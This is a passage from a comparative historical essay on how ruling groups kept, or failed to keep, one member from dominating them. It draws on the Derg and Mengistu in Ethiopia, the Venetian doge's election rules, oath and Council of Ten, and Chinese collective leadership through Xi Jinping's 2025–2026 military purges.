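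The new rules lasted five weeks. On 3 February 1977 Mengistu's supporters, helped by the officer in charge of security at the palace where the Derg met, seized Teferi, Alemayehu, Mogus and several others and shot them. The radio announced that they had been planning a coup. About a week later the Derg named Mengistu chairman. Atnafu, the last colleague of comparable rank, argued for building socialism more slowly, and in November 1977 Mengistu had him executed too.

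### The Red Terror

The Derg's main civilian opponent was the Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Party (EPRP), a Marxist party popular with students and teachers. It wanted an immediate civilian government. In the autumn of 1976 its gunmen tried to kill Mengistu and began assassinating officials and supporters of the Derg. The Derg was already arresting and executing the party's members.

The killing increased greatly after February 1977. In a speech that April, Mengistu smashed bottles of red liquid to show what would happen to the revolution's enemies. The government armed the *kebeles*, the neighbourhood associations that ran local affairs in the towns, and let their squads kill suspects without trial. Around the end of April, soldiers and *kebele* guards killed hundreds of young people in Addis Ababa who were preparing May Day protests. Later in 1977 the government turned on Meison, a rival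 Marxist party that had helped it against the EPRP. By the middle of 1978 it had crushed both parties in the cities.

Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of more than twenty. The human rights organisation Africa Watch concluded in 1991 that at least 10,000 people had died in Addis Ababa in 1977 alone, with perhaps as many again in the provinces. Many accounts give a figure of 500,000, often attributed to Amnesty International. Ethiopia's special prosecutor, who worked from the Derg's files after 1991, brought charges over nearly 9,000 killings and some 2,600 disappearances. Those numbers cover only cases that lawyers could document, so the real toll was higher, but no comparable evidence supports a figure of half a million. A total in the tens of thousands fits the evidence best.

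It is hard to say how much of this violence came from the struggle for control and how much from one-man rule, because the worst of it came while Mengistu was turning the struggle into one-man rule. The violence began because of the struggle. The Derg and the EPRP were already killing each other's people when Teferi was chairman, and a committee that had shot sixty prisoners after a vote might well have answered assassinations with terror of its own. Much of the killing was also local, as *kebele* leaders settled private quarrels. In the spring of 1977 the government executed one of these leaders for his excesses.

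But the February killings probably removed a chance to stop the violence. Days earlier Teferi had given a speech calling for unity on the left, and Mengistu's side accused the dead men of sympathy with the EPRP. Nobody knows whether they could have made peace with the EPRP while it was still shooting officials, but after their deaths no one of similar standing in the Derg was likely to propose it. Somalia's invasion in July 1977 gave Mengistu another reason, or excuse, to treat opponents as traitors.

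The terror faded in 1978, when Mengistu was stronger than ever, so unchecked power did not require constant killing in the cities. The larger disasters of his later years happened in the countryside. Famine killed between 400,000 and a million people from 1983 to 1985. Drought and long-running wars would have caused hardship under any government, but Mengistu's army destroyed crops and markets in rebel areas and hindered relief there. His government then moved about 600,000 people to the south and west, many of them by force, and tens of thousands died. By then no colleague could have made him change course.

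### Why one junta could still refuse

Merino's position rested on the navy, which would have remained even if Pinochet had removed him. Leigh's dismissal came closest to testing this. The air force lost its commander and most of its generals, but it kept its bases, its men and its seat on the junta. To destroy the junta, Pinochet would have had to subdue other armed services.

The Derg's members had no such bases. They had come to Addis Ababa as delegates of units that most of them did not command, and the attack on the engineers in 1974 showed units what could happen if they disagreed with the committee. Whoever controlled the guards at the meeting place could kill the majority. Beria's colleagues had understood this danger in 1953 and brought their own officers to the meeting. The reorganisation of December 1976 took offices away from Mengistu but left him his armed supporters. A committee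 of 120 also found it hard to act together against one member, while a few determined men could act quickly.

Separate commands cannot be the whole explanation, because Argentina had them too and no officer there became as dominant as Pinochet. This was perhaps because Argentina's commanders had to retire after a few years, while Pinochet led Chile's army for a quarter of a century. Chile's services also had long traditions of discipline and faced no war at home on the scale of Ethiopia's. Ethiopia had just lost the monarchy that had held its institutions together, and the junior soldiers who replaced it had little experience of obeying one another.

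At the end of the 1980s, officers in Chile and Ethiopia still had different ways of resisting their rulers. Matthei and his colleagues had told Pinochet no in a meeting and kept their commands. Ethiopian generals who wanted to end Mengistu's ruinous wars had no body in which they could outvote him, so seven months later, in May 1989, they attempted a coup while he was travelling to East Germany. It failed, and a year later Mengistu had a dozen of them executed.

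## Venice: how an oligarchy restrained its doge for five centuries

The doge was Venice's head of state for life, but from the late twelfth century he could decide very little alone. Between 1268 and 1797, when Napoleon's invasion ended the republic, 75 men became doge under the same election rules. None came to dominate his colleagues as Pinochet or Mengistu did, although one plotted to.

Earlier doges had been closer to kings. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that every doge from 810 to 1032 had a family tie to another doge. Opponents often had to exile or kill a doge to replace him. *What is a good doge?* (2022) recounts one revolt in which a crowd trapped Pietro IV Candiano and his son in the palace and set it on fire.

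Trade with Constantinople and the Levant then enriched a growing number of merchants. In 1032, after a revolt, a silk merchant became doge. From then on doges could not name their successors and had to abide by the decisions of two judges. Puga and Trefler point out that, in theory, Venetians had always elected their doge and he had always answered to judges. Doges now respected these principles because the merchants together were strong enough to insist. In 1172 a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II after his fleet came home in disarray from an expedition against the Byzantine Empire. The leading families used the vacancy to set up an elected assembly, the Great Council.

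### Who ruled

By the fifteenth century power lay with a set of councils whose members all came from the nobility.

| Body | Size | Length of office | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Council | About 400 before 1297, roughly 1,000 soon afterwards, over 2,000 in the sixteenth century | Life | Filled most other offices |
| Senate | 60 at first, later about 300 with extra members and officials | One year | Trade, war and foreign policy |
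| Ducal councillors | 6, one for each district of the city | One year at most | Governed alongside the doge |
| Council of Ten | 10, who sat with the doge and his councillors | One year | State security |
| Doge | 1 | Life | Presided over the councils |

The doge needed the assent of at least four of his six councillors, and they could act without him. Councillors and members of the Council of Ten could not serve consecutive terms. González de Lara (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of Constitutionalism*, argues that Venice curbed abuses by giving each office holder little discretion and watching him closely. The doge still had real influence because he sat in every important council for life while the men around him changed.

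### Ten rounds of lots and votes

The families changed how they chose a doge several times after 1172. In 1229 an electoral college of forty tied, so the families raised its size to 41. In 1268 they added lotteries. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) sets out the resulting procedure, which began with all members of the Great Council aged thirty or over.

| Round | What happened | Votes each person needed |
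|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lots picked 30 members of the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lots reduced the 30 to 9 | – |
| 3 | The 9 named 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lots reduced the 40 to 12 | – |
| 5 | The 12 named 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lots reduced the 25 to 9 | – |
| 7 | The 9 named 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lots reduced the 45 to 11 | – |
| 9 | The 11 named 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge | 25 of 41 |

No family could have more than one member on any committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. Officials shut the electors in a wing of the palace with boarded windows until they had finished. An election took about four days on average in the fourteenth century and twelve in the early seventeenth. In 1618 the last round alone took 30 days, and the winner died 35 days later.

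### What the procedure made harder

Nobody could know in advance who would be among the final 41, so a candidate could not simply bribe them. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) shows that if two disciplined factions each backed a candidate, the lotteries could also force them to bargain. The nine men left after the second round would be decisive. A faction with at least seven of the nine could fill the next committee with its own people and control every later round. If neither faction had seven, they would have to bargain. In a council of 480, this deadlock is more likely than not once the smaller faction has 138 members, or 29 per cent.

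They estimated that a faction with three of the nine places would go on to win about 20 per cent of the time, with four 39 per cent, with five 61 per cent and with six 80 per cent. Combining these figures with the odds of drawing each number of places gives a faction's overall chances in a large council:

| Faction's share of the council | Chance under simple majority vote | Chance under the 1268 rules |
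|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 7% |
| 30% | 0 | 19% |
| 40% | 0 | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% |

A plotter who bought a bare majority of the council could therefore still lose, but one who bought only a third had some chance of winning, which he would not have had under a simple majority vote. Mowbray and Gollmann accept weaker resistance to small-scale corruption than majority voting offers in exchange for stronger resistance to large-scale corruption.

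Molinari proved more generally that, in a simpler system with one lottery and one vote, a minority's chance of winning rises with the size of the majority required but never exceeds its share of the assembly. She assumes that when neither side has enough votes, each side's chance of getting its way equals its share of the electors. *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) studies the last round and finds that the requirement of 25 votes out of 41 agrees with a modern formula for the smallest majority that prevents endless cycles, in which voters would replace every winner with someone else. The formula requires voters' preferences to be fairly similar, and the Venetians can only have reached the number by experience or luck.

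The model fits the historical record less well. The nobility was split between two rival groups, the old houses and the new houses. The old houses often voted as a bloc, yet they lost all 29 elections for doge from 1382 to 1612. If they had controlled 30 per cent of the council, the model would give them less than a 1 per cent chance of losing that many in a row. They may have controlled a smaller share, or the new houses may have been better at bargaining, which the model reduces to a simple proportion.

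The lotteries also deserve less credit than they usually get for keeping the office from becoming hereditary. Mowbray and Gollmann count seven cases before 1268 in which a doge came from his predecessor's family and only two afterwards, both involving brothers. But all seven date from before the mid-eleventh century, when doges lost the right to appoint a co-ruler. The families had therefore stopped hereditary succession two centuries before they designed the ten-round election.

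A clearer change after 1268 is that doges served for less time, 6.9 years on average compared with 11.4 before. *It's a Doge's Life* (Merelo 2023) treats the rarity of long tenures as an informal term limit. Electors preferred old men, who would not have long to build up a following, but they sometimes misjudged. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider aged 49, went from 17 votes in the ninth ballot of the final round to 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted to draw others to Foscari, then suddenly switched to him. He was doge for 34 years, longer than anyone else.

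### The oath and the inquiry

Every new doge swore an oath that listed what he could not do. Early versions forbade him to take state property, preside over cases against himself or correspond privately with foreign princes. He could not open official dispatches unless his councillors were present. From 1229 a commission of five revised the oath after each doge died. The text ran to 108 pages in 1595 and 301 in 1789.

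The commission made these revisions while the office was vacant, so no sitting doge could object, and anyone who wanted the post had to accept the new terms. Because doges were old, the office fell vacant about every seven years. In other ruling groups, a leader who gains a little power can use it to gain more, but when a doge died, his colleagues could take back whatever power he had gained.

A second commission examined the dead doge's conduct and could fine his heirs, which gave his family a reason to keep him honest. From 1473 the nobles also barred a doge's sons and grandsons from every council except the Great Council. The doge had to pay some state expenses himself, and not everyone wanted the job.

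### Falier's plot, 1355

Marino Falier was an old man and an experienced commander and diplomat when he became doge in September 1354. Two months later Genoa captured a Venetian fleet at Porto Longo in Greece, and many sailors blamed the nobles who had led it. Falier joined a conspiracy with commoners, among them the seafarer Bertuccio Isarello and the builder Filippo Calendario. They planned to gather armed men one night in April 1355, kill leading nobles and make Falier prince. According to a later story, which historians mostly doubt, he wanted revenge on a young noble who had insulted his wife.

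Some of the conspirators warned nobles they knew. The ducal councillors and the Council of Ten met without the doge, called out armed men and arrested the ringleaders. The Ten brought in twenty other nobles to help judge the doge. They had him beheaded in the palace on 17 April, two days after the plot was due to begin.

The lotteries and the oath did not stop Falier from trying to seize power. He failed because informers, by good luck, exposed the plot, and because his councillors had the authority to act without him and the Ten had the means to do so. Unlike Teferi Banti's colleagues in Ethiopia, who had only changed the rules, the Venetian councillors could call on more armed men than the man they wanted to stop.

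### Foscari's removal, 1457

Foscari, who plotted against nobody, led Venice through long and expensive wars against Milan and made enemies among the great families. In 1445 the Ten convicted his son Jacopo of taking gifts and banished him. They tried Jacopo twice more, once over a murder and once for contact with foreign rulers, and he died in exile in Crete in early 1457. After more than twenty years as doge, Foscari had too little personal power to protect his own son.

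Doge Francesco Foscari, grieving and in his eighties, stopped attending councils. In October 1457 the Council of Ten told him to resign. He objected that only his councillors and the Great Council could release him, and he was probably right about the law. The Ten threatened to confiscate his property, and he gave in. He died on 1 November, days after leaving the palace, and the republic gave him a doge's funeral.

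The nobles could evidently remove a doge who no longer did his work, whereas the Politburo kept the ailing Brezhnev until he died. However, the Ten had no legal power to remove the doge, an old man whose family some of them disliked. New laws in 1458 limited their authority.

### How rich families closed politics and trade

The families who restrained the doge did not place the same limits on themselves. Puga and Trefler collected the names of 8,178 people elected to the Great Council between 1261 and 1296 and found high turnover. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families had gained seats, most of them enriched by long-distance trade. Even some of the oldest families were losing seats.

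In February 1297 the council voted to change its membership rules. Anyone who had sat on it in the previous four years could stay with the approval of just 12 of the 40 members of the Council of Forty, another senior body. Newcomers faced stricter requirements, which later laws tightened further, and in 1323 membership became hereditary. Historians call this the *Serrata*, or closure. Afterwards families dropped out of the council at about a ninth of the earlier rate.

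The closure at first more than doubled the size of the council, as existing members admitted 107 families that had held no seats just before 1297. In Puga and Trefler's model, the richest merchants fear both losing power to newly rich rivals and provoking them to revolt. They therefore admit the most dangerous rivals, and the enlarged group then shuts everyone else out of the best trade.

The evidence on trade comes from a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied the money, and a merchant who travelled with the goods typically kept a quarter of the profit. A poor man could get rich this way. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving contracts from 1241 to 1261 and 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323. In 1324 a law forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Of the 34 contracts that survive from 1324 to 1342, only one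 involved a commoner.

The sample is small, and no contracts survive from 1262 to 1309. The later contracts might also come from notaries with richer clients. Puga and Trefler checked this by looking at a single notary who worked both before and after the law, and found that the share of that notary's contracts involving commoners fell from 7 in 44 to 1 in 34. Commoners continued to trade bulk goods on less profitable routes.

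From the 1320s the state also auctioned the use of its merchant galleys, which carried spices, silk and bullion. Only nobles could bid, and over time a few of them took over this trade too. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty people from seventeen families owned 38 per cent of all galley shares, and some operators fixed prices. Puga and Trefler traced 6,959 noble marriages and found that the families at the centre of the fifteenth-century marriage network had held many council seats before 1297. Meanwhile many nobles grew poor and lived off minor government posts.

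However, Venice had a long internal peace, with no serious attempt to overthrow its government between 1355 and 1797. Genoa, a similar trading republic, suffered repeated fights between clans and more than once invited an outside power to restore order. Some historians credit the closure for Venice's peace, since hundreds of families with a guaranteed share in power had little reason to fight over it. But the years from 1300 to 1355 were the most violent in Venice's internal history since 976, and at least some of the rebels were angry about the closure.

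Venice was also a reliable borrower by medieval standards. In 1262 it combined its debts into a single fund that paid 5 per cent a year. Wealthy citizens had to lend to the fund, so the nobles who decided whether the state would pay were often its creditors. Venice still suspended interest during a desperate war with Genoa around 1380 and fell years behind on payments in the fifteenth century. The fund was older than the closure of the Great Council, so hereditary rule cannot have made it possible.

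The closure also did not ruin the economy, at least for a long time. Industries such as woollens, glass and printing grew, and by the mid-sixteenth century they mattered more than shipping. The main losers were the commoners who might have made fortunes at sea and then claimed a seat in the council.

### The Council of Ten

In June 1310 a group of nobles and their supporters tried to seize the palace. A defector gave them away, and a storm kept their columns from joining up. A few weeks later the Great Council set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the remaining rebels, and never disbanded it. The Ten had their own police by 1319. According to Puga and Trefler, as few as twenty families controlled the Ten in the fourteenth century.

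The Ten later ran spies at home and abroad, collected written denunciations and tried suspects in secret. In 1539 they created a smaller tribunal of three State Inquisitors, who could convict people of treason on their own. Secrecy let the Ten move quickly against plotters, as in 1355, but made their mistakes hard to catch. In 1622 they had Antonio Foscarini, a senator and former ambassador, strangled for selling secrets to foreign powers. Ten months later they admitted that his accusers had lied.

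The Council of Ten had enough power that it could have become a junta, but several rules made that difficult. Members served for a year, no two could come from the same family, and the three who acted as heads changed every month. Venice's secret police was as feared as Beria's ministry was among Soviet leaders, but it therefore had no permanent head who could use it against his colleagues. The Great Council could also refuse to fill places. In 1582 it would not elect the fifteen or so additional nobles who had joined the Ten in major decisions, and the Ten lost much of their hold over finance and foreign policy to the Senate.

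### Conditions that may not travel

*Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) argues that limits on an elite work only if they are self-enforcing, and that Venice's dispersed offices, complicated elections, term limits and oaths were. A noble who helped a doge seize power would have given up his own chance of office and put his property at another man's mercy. This incentive to refuse depended on circumstances that few modern ruling groups share.

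One was the size of the ruling class. A doge who wanted to buy or frighten his way to power had to deal with hundreds of nobles, not three or four fellow commanders. Large numbers also made the lotteries possible, since drawing lots among five people does little to hide who might be chosen. Size alone was not enough, though, since one man came to dominate Ethiopia's committee of about 120 soldiers.

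Venetian nobles also had their own fortunes in ships, cargoes and loans that the doge did not control, whereas a Soviet regional secretary owed his job and flat to the party. Wealth became much more concentrated after 1400, and poor nobles sold their votes. But they could sell to any of several rich families, and no family grew rich enough to buy the rest.

The last condition was that Venice kept no standing army in the capital under one commander. It fought its wars on the Italian mainland largely with hired captains, and sent nobles to watch them. When the Ten suspected one of these captains, the Count of Carmagnola, of dealing with Milan, they invited him to Venice for talks in 1432, arrested him and had him beheaded. Falier had no troops of his own either, so he had to recruit men from the docks and workshops, and some of them revealed the plot.

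## China, 1978–2026: collective leadership and its replacement by one man's rule

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party until his death in 1976. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, then outmanoeuvred Mao's chosen heir. In Torigian's view, Deng relied more on prestige and army ties than on votes. From 1978 Deng and his colleagues tried to ensure that nobody could rule as Mao had. Their system produced two orderly changes of party leader, from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao in 2002 and from Hu to Xi Jinping in 2012. Xi then concentrated power in himself. By late 2026 the commission that commands the armed forces had seven seats but only two active members, including Xi.

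### Deng's diagnosis and remedies

In a speech in August 1980, Deng warned that "over-concentration of power is liable to give rise to arbitrary rule". Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, notes that Deng blamed a system that concentrated so much power in one man, rather than Mao as an individual, for the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and mass violence that began in 1966.

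The party had tried collective leadership before. Miller, in *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi Jinping as General Secretary*, dates the first attempt at the top to the 1956 party congress, held months after Khrushchev denounced Stalin. The congress set up a six-man Politburo Standing Committee that brought together the heads of the party, the government and the army. Mao had second thoughts by 1959 and soon began working against the arrangement. It collapsed in 1966, and the Standing Committee appointed in 1969 never met.

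Deng revived the design of 1956 and added rules. A party secretary was to have one vote on his committee, like everyone else. Regulations of February 1980 forbade officials to celebrate leaders' birthdays or name streets after them. In 1982 the party abolished Mao's old post of chairman, which left the general secretary as its formal head. The main remedies had mixed fortunes:

| Remedy | What it required | What became of it |
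|---|---|---|
| Term limits | From 1982, at most two five-year terms for the state president | Nobody wrote such a limit for the general secretary, and the legislature abolished the president's in 2018 |
| Retirement ages | Politburo members to retire at 70 from 1997 and at 68 from 2002 | Never written down. Jiang exempted himself at 71, and Xi stayed on at 69 |
| Regular party congresses | One every five years | Kept since 1977, even in times of crisis |
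| Divided portfolios | Each Standing Committee member to run his own policy field | Went furthest under Hu. Xi took charge of many fields himself |

### The elders and Tiananmen

In the 1980s the most powerful people in China often held lesser posts than the people they supervised. Deng chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, but he was never general secretary. Chen Yun, a veteran economic planner who had reached the Politburo long before Deng, led the more conservative wing of the party. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (Fewsmith 2021) describes how each wing held posts that the other needed. Zhao Ziyang, the reformist premier, could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission. Hu Yaobang, the general secretary, could not control the party's Propaganda Department. Party elders forced Hu out in January 1987.

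Zhao replaced him. Deng left the Standing Committee later that year, but a secret party decision required the committee to refer the most important questions to him. Zhao revealed this to the visiting Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in May 1989, while student protesters occupied Tiananmen Square.

By then demonstrations against inflation and corruption were spreading to more than 130 cities. Zhao wanted to talk to the protesters, but Li Peng, who had succeeded him as premier, wanted to suppress them. On 17 May 1989 the Standing Committee met at Deng's house and could not agree, so Deng decided on martial law. Zhao later wrote that the five members never formally voted. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into the centre of Beijing. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

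The 1989 crackdown fits neither collective leadership nor personalist rule well, because a divided leadership under a dominant elder carried it out. Zhao and, by Fewsmith's account, Qiao Shi, another member of the Standing Committee, opposed using force, but they had no troops and the generals obeyed Deng. Unlike Mao in his last years, though, Deng did not act alone, since other elders had also pressed for martial law.

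Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. His replacement, Jiang, came from Shanghai and had few allies in the capital, so Deng strengthened him by putting him in charge of both the party and the military commission. Jiang later became state president as well. Deng had warned against concentrated power in 1980, but the elders now feared that dividing it had nearly ended their rule. Shirk considers the combination of these posts a lasting effect of the crisis. Vietnam's Communist Party instead divided its top offices among several people.

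Deng also chose the leader after Jiang, although he had once called it "feudal" for a ruler to name his successor. In 1992 he had Hu Jintao, then 49, promoted to the Standing Committee as Jiang's heir. Jiang handed over the party leadership in 2002 but remained chairman of the military commission until 2004. He enlarged the Standing Committee from seven members to nine, which made room for two more of his protégés. He also promoted two generals to vice-chairman of the commission, and in ten years Hu never managed to put his own followers in those posts.

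### Growing institutions or a balance of power?

Many scholars nevertheless thought China's leaders were learning to follow rules. In 2003 the political scientist Andrew Nathan coined the phrase "authoritarian resilience" and offered Hu's succession as his main evidence. No earlier succession in Communist China had been arranged so far ahead and carried out so closely to plan. Nathan also thought that merit was becoming more important in promotions relative to factional ties, and that specialised agencies were gaining authority. Cheng Li argued that the party's rival coalitions had reason to compromise because they had different skills. In Miller's account, leaders were slowly and deliberately building up rules that were producing government by consensus.

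Fewsmith thinks they mistook norms and balances for institutions, which he defines as widely accepted rules, hard to change, that determine how leaders rise and hand over power. Institutions need a third party to enforce them, and China had no court or legislature that could overrule the party's leaders. Norms are customs that a strong leader can bend, and balances shift whenever someone dies or loses power. Jiang, for example, introduced a retirement age of 70 to remove Qiao Shi, and the party lowered it to 68 in 2002 to remove another popular rival.

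Hu's succession is better evidence for Nathan than Fewsmith allows. Deng had been dead for five years by 2002 and could not punish Jiang for ignoring his wishes. Fewsmith's explanation is that Qiao, as he was leaving the leadership in 1997, told senior party members that the Standing Committee had approved Deng's choice. Jiang could no longer quietly substitute an aide he preferred. A bargain known to enough powerful people could apparently bind a leader without an outside enforcer, but it did not make Jiang give up command of the army on time.

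The elders who ignored the formal rules also did much to restrain the general secretary, because they had followers to protect. Hu gave up all his posts promptly in 2012 and 2013, as a reformer would have wished, and did not interfere with Xi. Jiang was already in his late eighties. Xi therefore faced fewer informal checks than Hu had, and the formal checks were no stronger.

Svolik wrote in 2012 that Xi would "be expected to serve no more than two five-year terms" and would answer to party bodies that balanced two coalitions. Fewsmith treats this as a failed prediction, although Shirk reads Svolik as questioning whether the system could bind Xi. Svolik's theory that formal bodies need force behind them has held up better than his forecast.

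Miller still argued in 2015 that collective leadership had survived. At the time, Xi chaired three new policy groups, but at least two other Standing Committee members sat on each. State media referred to a "leadership collective" and credited no ideological doctrine to Xi personally. By the end of 2017, however, the party had declared him its "core" and written "Xi Jinping Thought" into its constitution. As with Stalin's Politburo, committee membership lists showed little about whether any member could refuse him.

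### Logrolling under Hu

Hu's Standing Committee came close to the shared rule that Deng had prescribed. Each of its nine members had authority over his own policy field, and Hu was first among equals. Susan Shirk expected such a group to be cautious because it decided by consensus. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Susan L. Shirk* (2023), she explains that China's conduct in the South China Sea between 2006 and 2008 changed her mind. Chinese patrol ships and fishing boats rammed Vietnamese and Philippine vessels there and even confronted the American navy. Ordinary Chinese nationalists had shown little interest in that sea, so public pressure was an unlikely cause.

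She attributes this to logrolling, the same trading of favors that Rome's triumvirs used to draw up their lists of victims. Government agencies gained larger budgets and more power by exaggerating foreign threats and acting aggressively. Each agency had a patron on the Standing Committee, and the other members endorsed its actions because they wanted the same indulgence for their own agencies.

The same trade increased control at home. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the authorities tightened censorship and expanded "grid management", which divides neighbourhoods into small cells for officials to monitor. From 2006 the state also reasserted its dominance of the economy in the name of home-grown technology.

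Shirk took this theory from the political scientist Jack Snyder, whose *Myths of Empire* (1991) used it to explain why Germany and Japan overexpanded before the world wars. In imperial Germany, heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia. Each side got its policy by accepting the other's, and Germany ended up with more enemies than either had wanted.

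Giving every member a veto does not prevent this. Suppose each of three rulers has a project that is worth 5 to him but costs each ruler 1 and the rest of the country 6. If all three projects go ahead, each ruler gains 5 and pays 3, a net gain of 2, while the rest of the country loses 18. A ruler who blocked a colleague's project would save 1 but risk having his own blocked in return.

Shirk's argument can explain why China became more assertive abroad and tightened control at home in the same years. But China also had more money and ships than before, and riots in Tibet in March 2008 gave officials another reason to worry about unrest. Both trends continued under Xi, even though he broke up the separate domains that had supposedly caused them. Either two different mechanisms produced similar results, as Shirk believes, or something other than the form of leadership caused part of the change.

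It is easier to argue that logrolling caused corruption and drift. Hu's colleagues avoided questioning one another for fear of an open split, so ministers and generals could enrich themselves, and economic reform stalled. The leaders also didn't stop Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, from campaigning openly for promotion. They removed him in 2012 only after his police chief fled to an American consulate with information about the murder of a British businessman. By then much of the party elite wanted a more forceful leader.

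### How Xi took control

Xi began with few close associates in the leadership. At least three of the seven members of the 2012 Standing Committee came from Jiang's network. But unlike Hu, he took over the military commission at once, and he had a mandate to attack corruption.

The first major target was Zhou Yongkang, who had run the police and security services until 2012. By custom, Standing Committee members were safe from prosecution even after they retired. Fewsmith infers that Xi's colleagues and the elders, including Jiang, must have agreed to break that custom, giving up a protection they might later need themselves. Corruption was real and the public welcomed the campaign, which made it hard to oppose.

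By late 2017 the party had punished almost 1.4 million members, including more than a hundred generals and admirals and Jiang's two military vice-chairmen. The Central Committee is the body of about two hundred officials that formally elects the top leaders. Seventeen of its full members lost their seats before the 2017 congress, compared with a previous record of four.

The Central Committee could do little about this because, like its Soviet namesake, it elects leaders who control its members' careers. In 2007 and 2012 it had at least held straw polls on candidates for promotion, and many observers believe that Xi owed his rise to the 2007 poll. In 2017 he replaced the polls with private interviews and conducted 57 of them himself. Only 78 of the 205 full members (38 per cent) kept their seats that year, compared with about half at a normal congress.

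The party kept some customs at its 2017 congress. Xi's ally Wang Qishan retired at the usual age, and the new Standing Committee still included men linked to Jiang and Hu. But Xi did not promote a successor, and in March 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency. That office gave him less power than his party and military posts, so the change mattered mainly because it showed he meant to stay. He took a third term as party leader in October 2022 and filled the Standing Committee with allies.

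Shirk suggested in 2018 that officials who had lost patronage and hopes of promotion might resist Xi in his second term. If any did, it was not visible to outsiders. She also noted that Xi required senior officials to criticise themselves and pledge loyalty to him, which made it harder for them to organise.

### The purges of 2025–2026

The military commission that took office in 2022 had seven members, and Xi removed five of them. The first was Li Shangfu, the defence minister, in 2023. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, and Miao Hua, who had run political work in the armed forces. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, long considered a close ally of Xi, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

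The Politburo expelled Zhang and Liu from the party on 21 September 2026. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the official charges as forming cliques, disloyalty and taking bribes for promotions. Outsiders cannot check these charges. The Politburo acted on reports from the military commission, whose only active members by then were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general responsible for military discipline.

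The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at a meeting from 26 to 29 October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览* (2026), a summary of the personnel changes, counts 33 people expelled from the party, including 24 full members of the Committee. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members attended; the 2022 congress had elected 205. The difference of 43 is not an exact count of those purged, because alternates fill some vacancies and members may be absent for other reasons.

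In November, Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) reported that these removals had left two of the commission's seven seats filled. In early December, Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) still described Zhang Shengmin as vice-chairman, and there was no report of new members.

Xi has not replaced the generals he purged, whereas Pinochet's junta gave Leigh's seat to another air force general the same day it dismissed him. This suggests that no service or faction in China was strong enough to insist on a replacement. Xi may nonetheless feel less secure, as other rulers have after removing potential opponents, and the purge may also mean that he saw the generals as a threat.

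The purge has harmed the armed forces. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) raised doubts about readiness for a war over Taiwan. These doubts might discourage Xi from starting such a war, but only if the remaining generals dare to tell him about them.

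### Results under Mao, the collective leaders and Xi

Mao's rule was by far the deadliest of the three periods. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward lie between 15 and 45 million, and the Cultural Revolution probably killed more than a million people. Mao's colleagues had a chance to limit the famine in the summer of 1959, when Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Leap at a party meeting, but they let Mao dismiss him. A campaign against other critics followed, officials kept reporting false harvest figures, and the famine peaked in 1960.

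Nothing on that scale happened between 1978 and 2012, and few countries grew faster. Shared rule may have helped, but Deng's generation had also suffered under Mao and feared a repetition even without formal rules against one. The collective leadership also did serious harm beyond the killings of 1989. Its one-child policy led to about 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, many of them forced. The policy lasted 35 years, until the party abandoned it under Xi. Birth rates had fallen long before then, but a large family-planning bureaucracy had an interest in keeping the policy.

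In Shirk's view, errors under Xi come instead from officials' fear of being purged. They compete to prove their loyalty, so they may carry out his policies more extremely than he intended. They also hide the policies' harmful effects from him. She mentions the crackdown on private business, which added to unemployment, and the "zero-COVID" policy of stamping out every outbreak. Zero-COVID kept deaths very low at first, but the government persisted with harsh lockdowns through 2022 and then dropped them suddenly that December, when many old people were not fully vaccinated. Most independent estimates of the deaths that followed are between one and two million.

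Officials hid bad news under collective leadership too. They concealed the spread of SARS in early 2003. Hu's government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing that April, and reporting improved quickly. In 2022 the failing zero-COVID policy was Xi's own, and only he could change it.

Repression has become harsher under Xi, most of all in the western region of Xinjiang, where the authorities held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps from 2017. Economic growth fell from about 10 per cent a year in the three decades before 2012 to about 5 per cent in the mid-2020s. Fewsmith attributes part of the slowdown to stalled reform. But the workforce was also shrinking, and a building boom that began before Xi had left heavy debts, so China's slowdown alone cannot show whether one-man rule generally reduces growth.

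China has also lost the predictable succession that impressed Nathan. Xi will be 74 at the 2027 congress, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that observers widely expect him to secure a fourth term there. If he died before then, the party would have no designated heir, and only one general would be left on the commission that commands the army.

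## Which rules kept ruling groups from falling under one member

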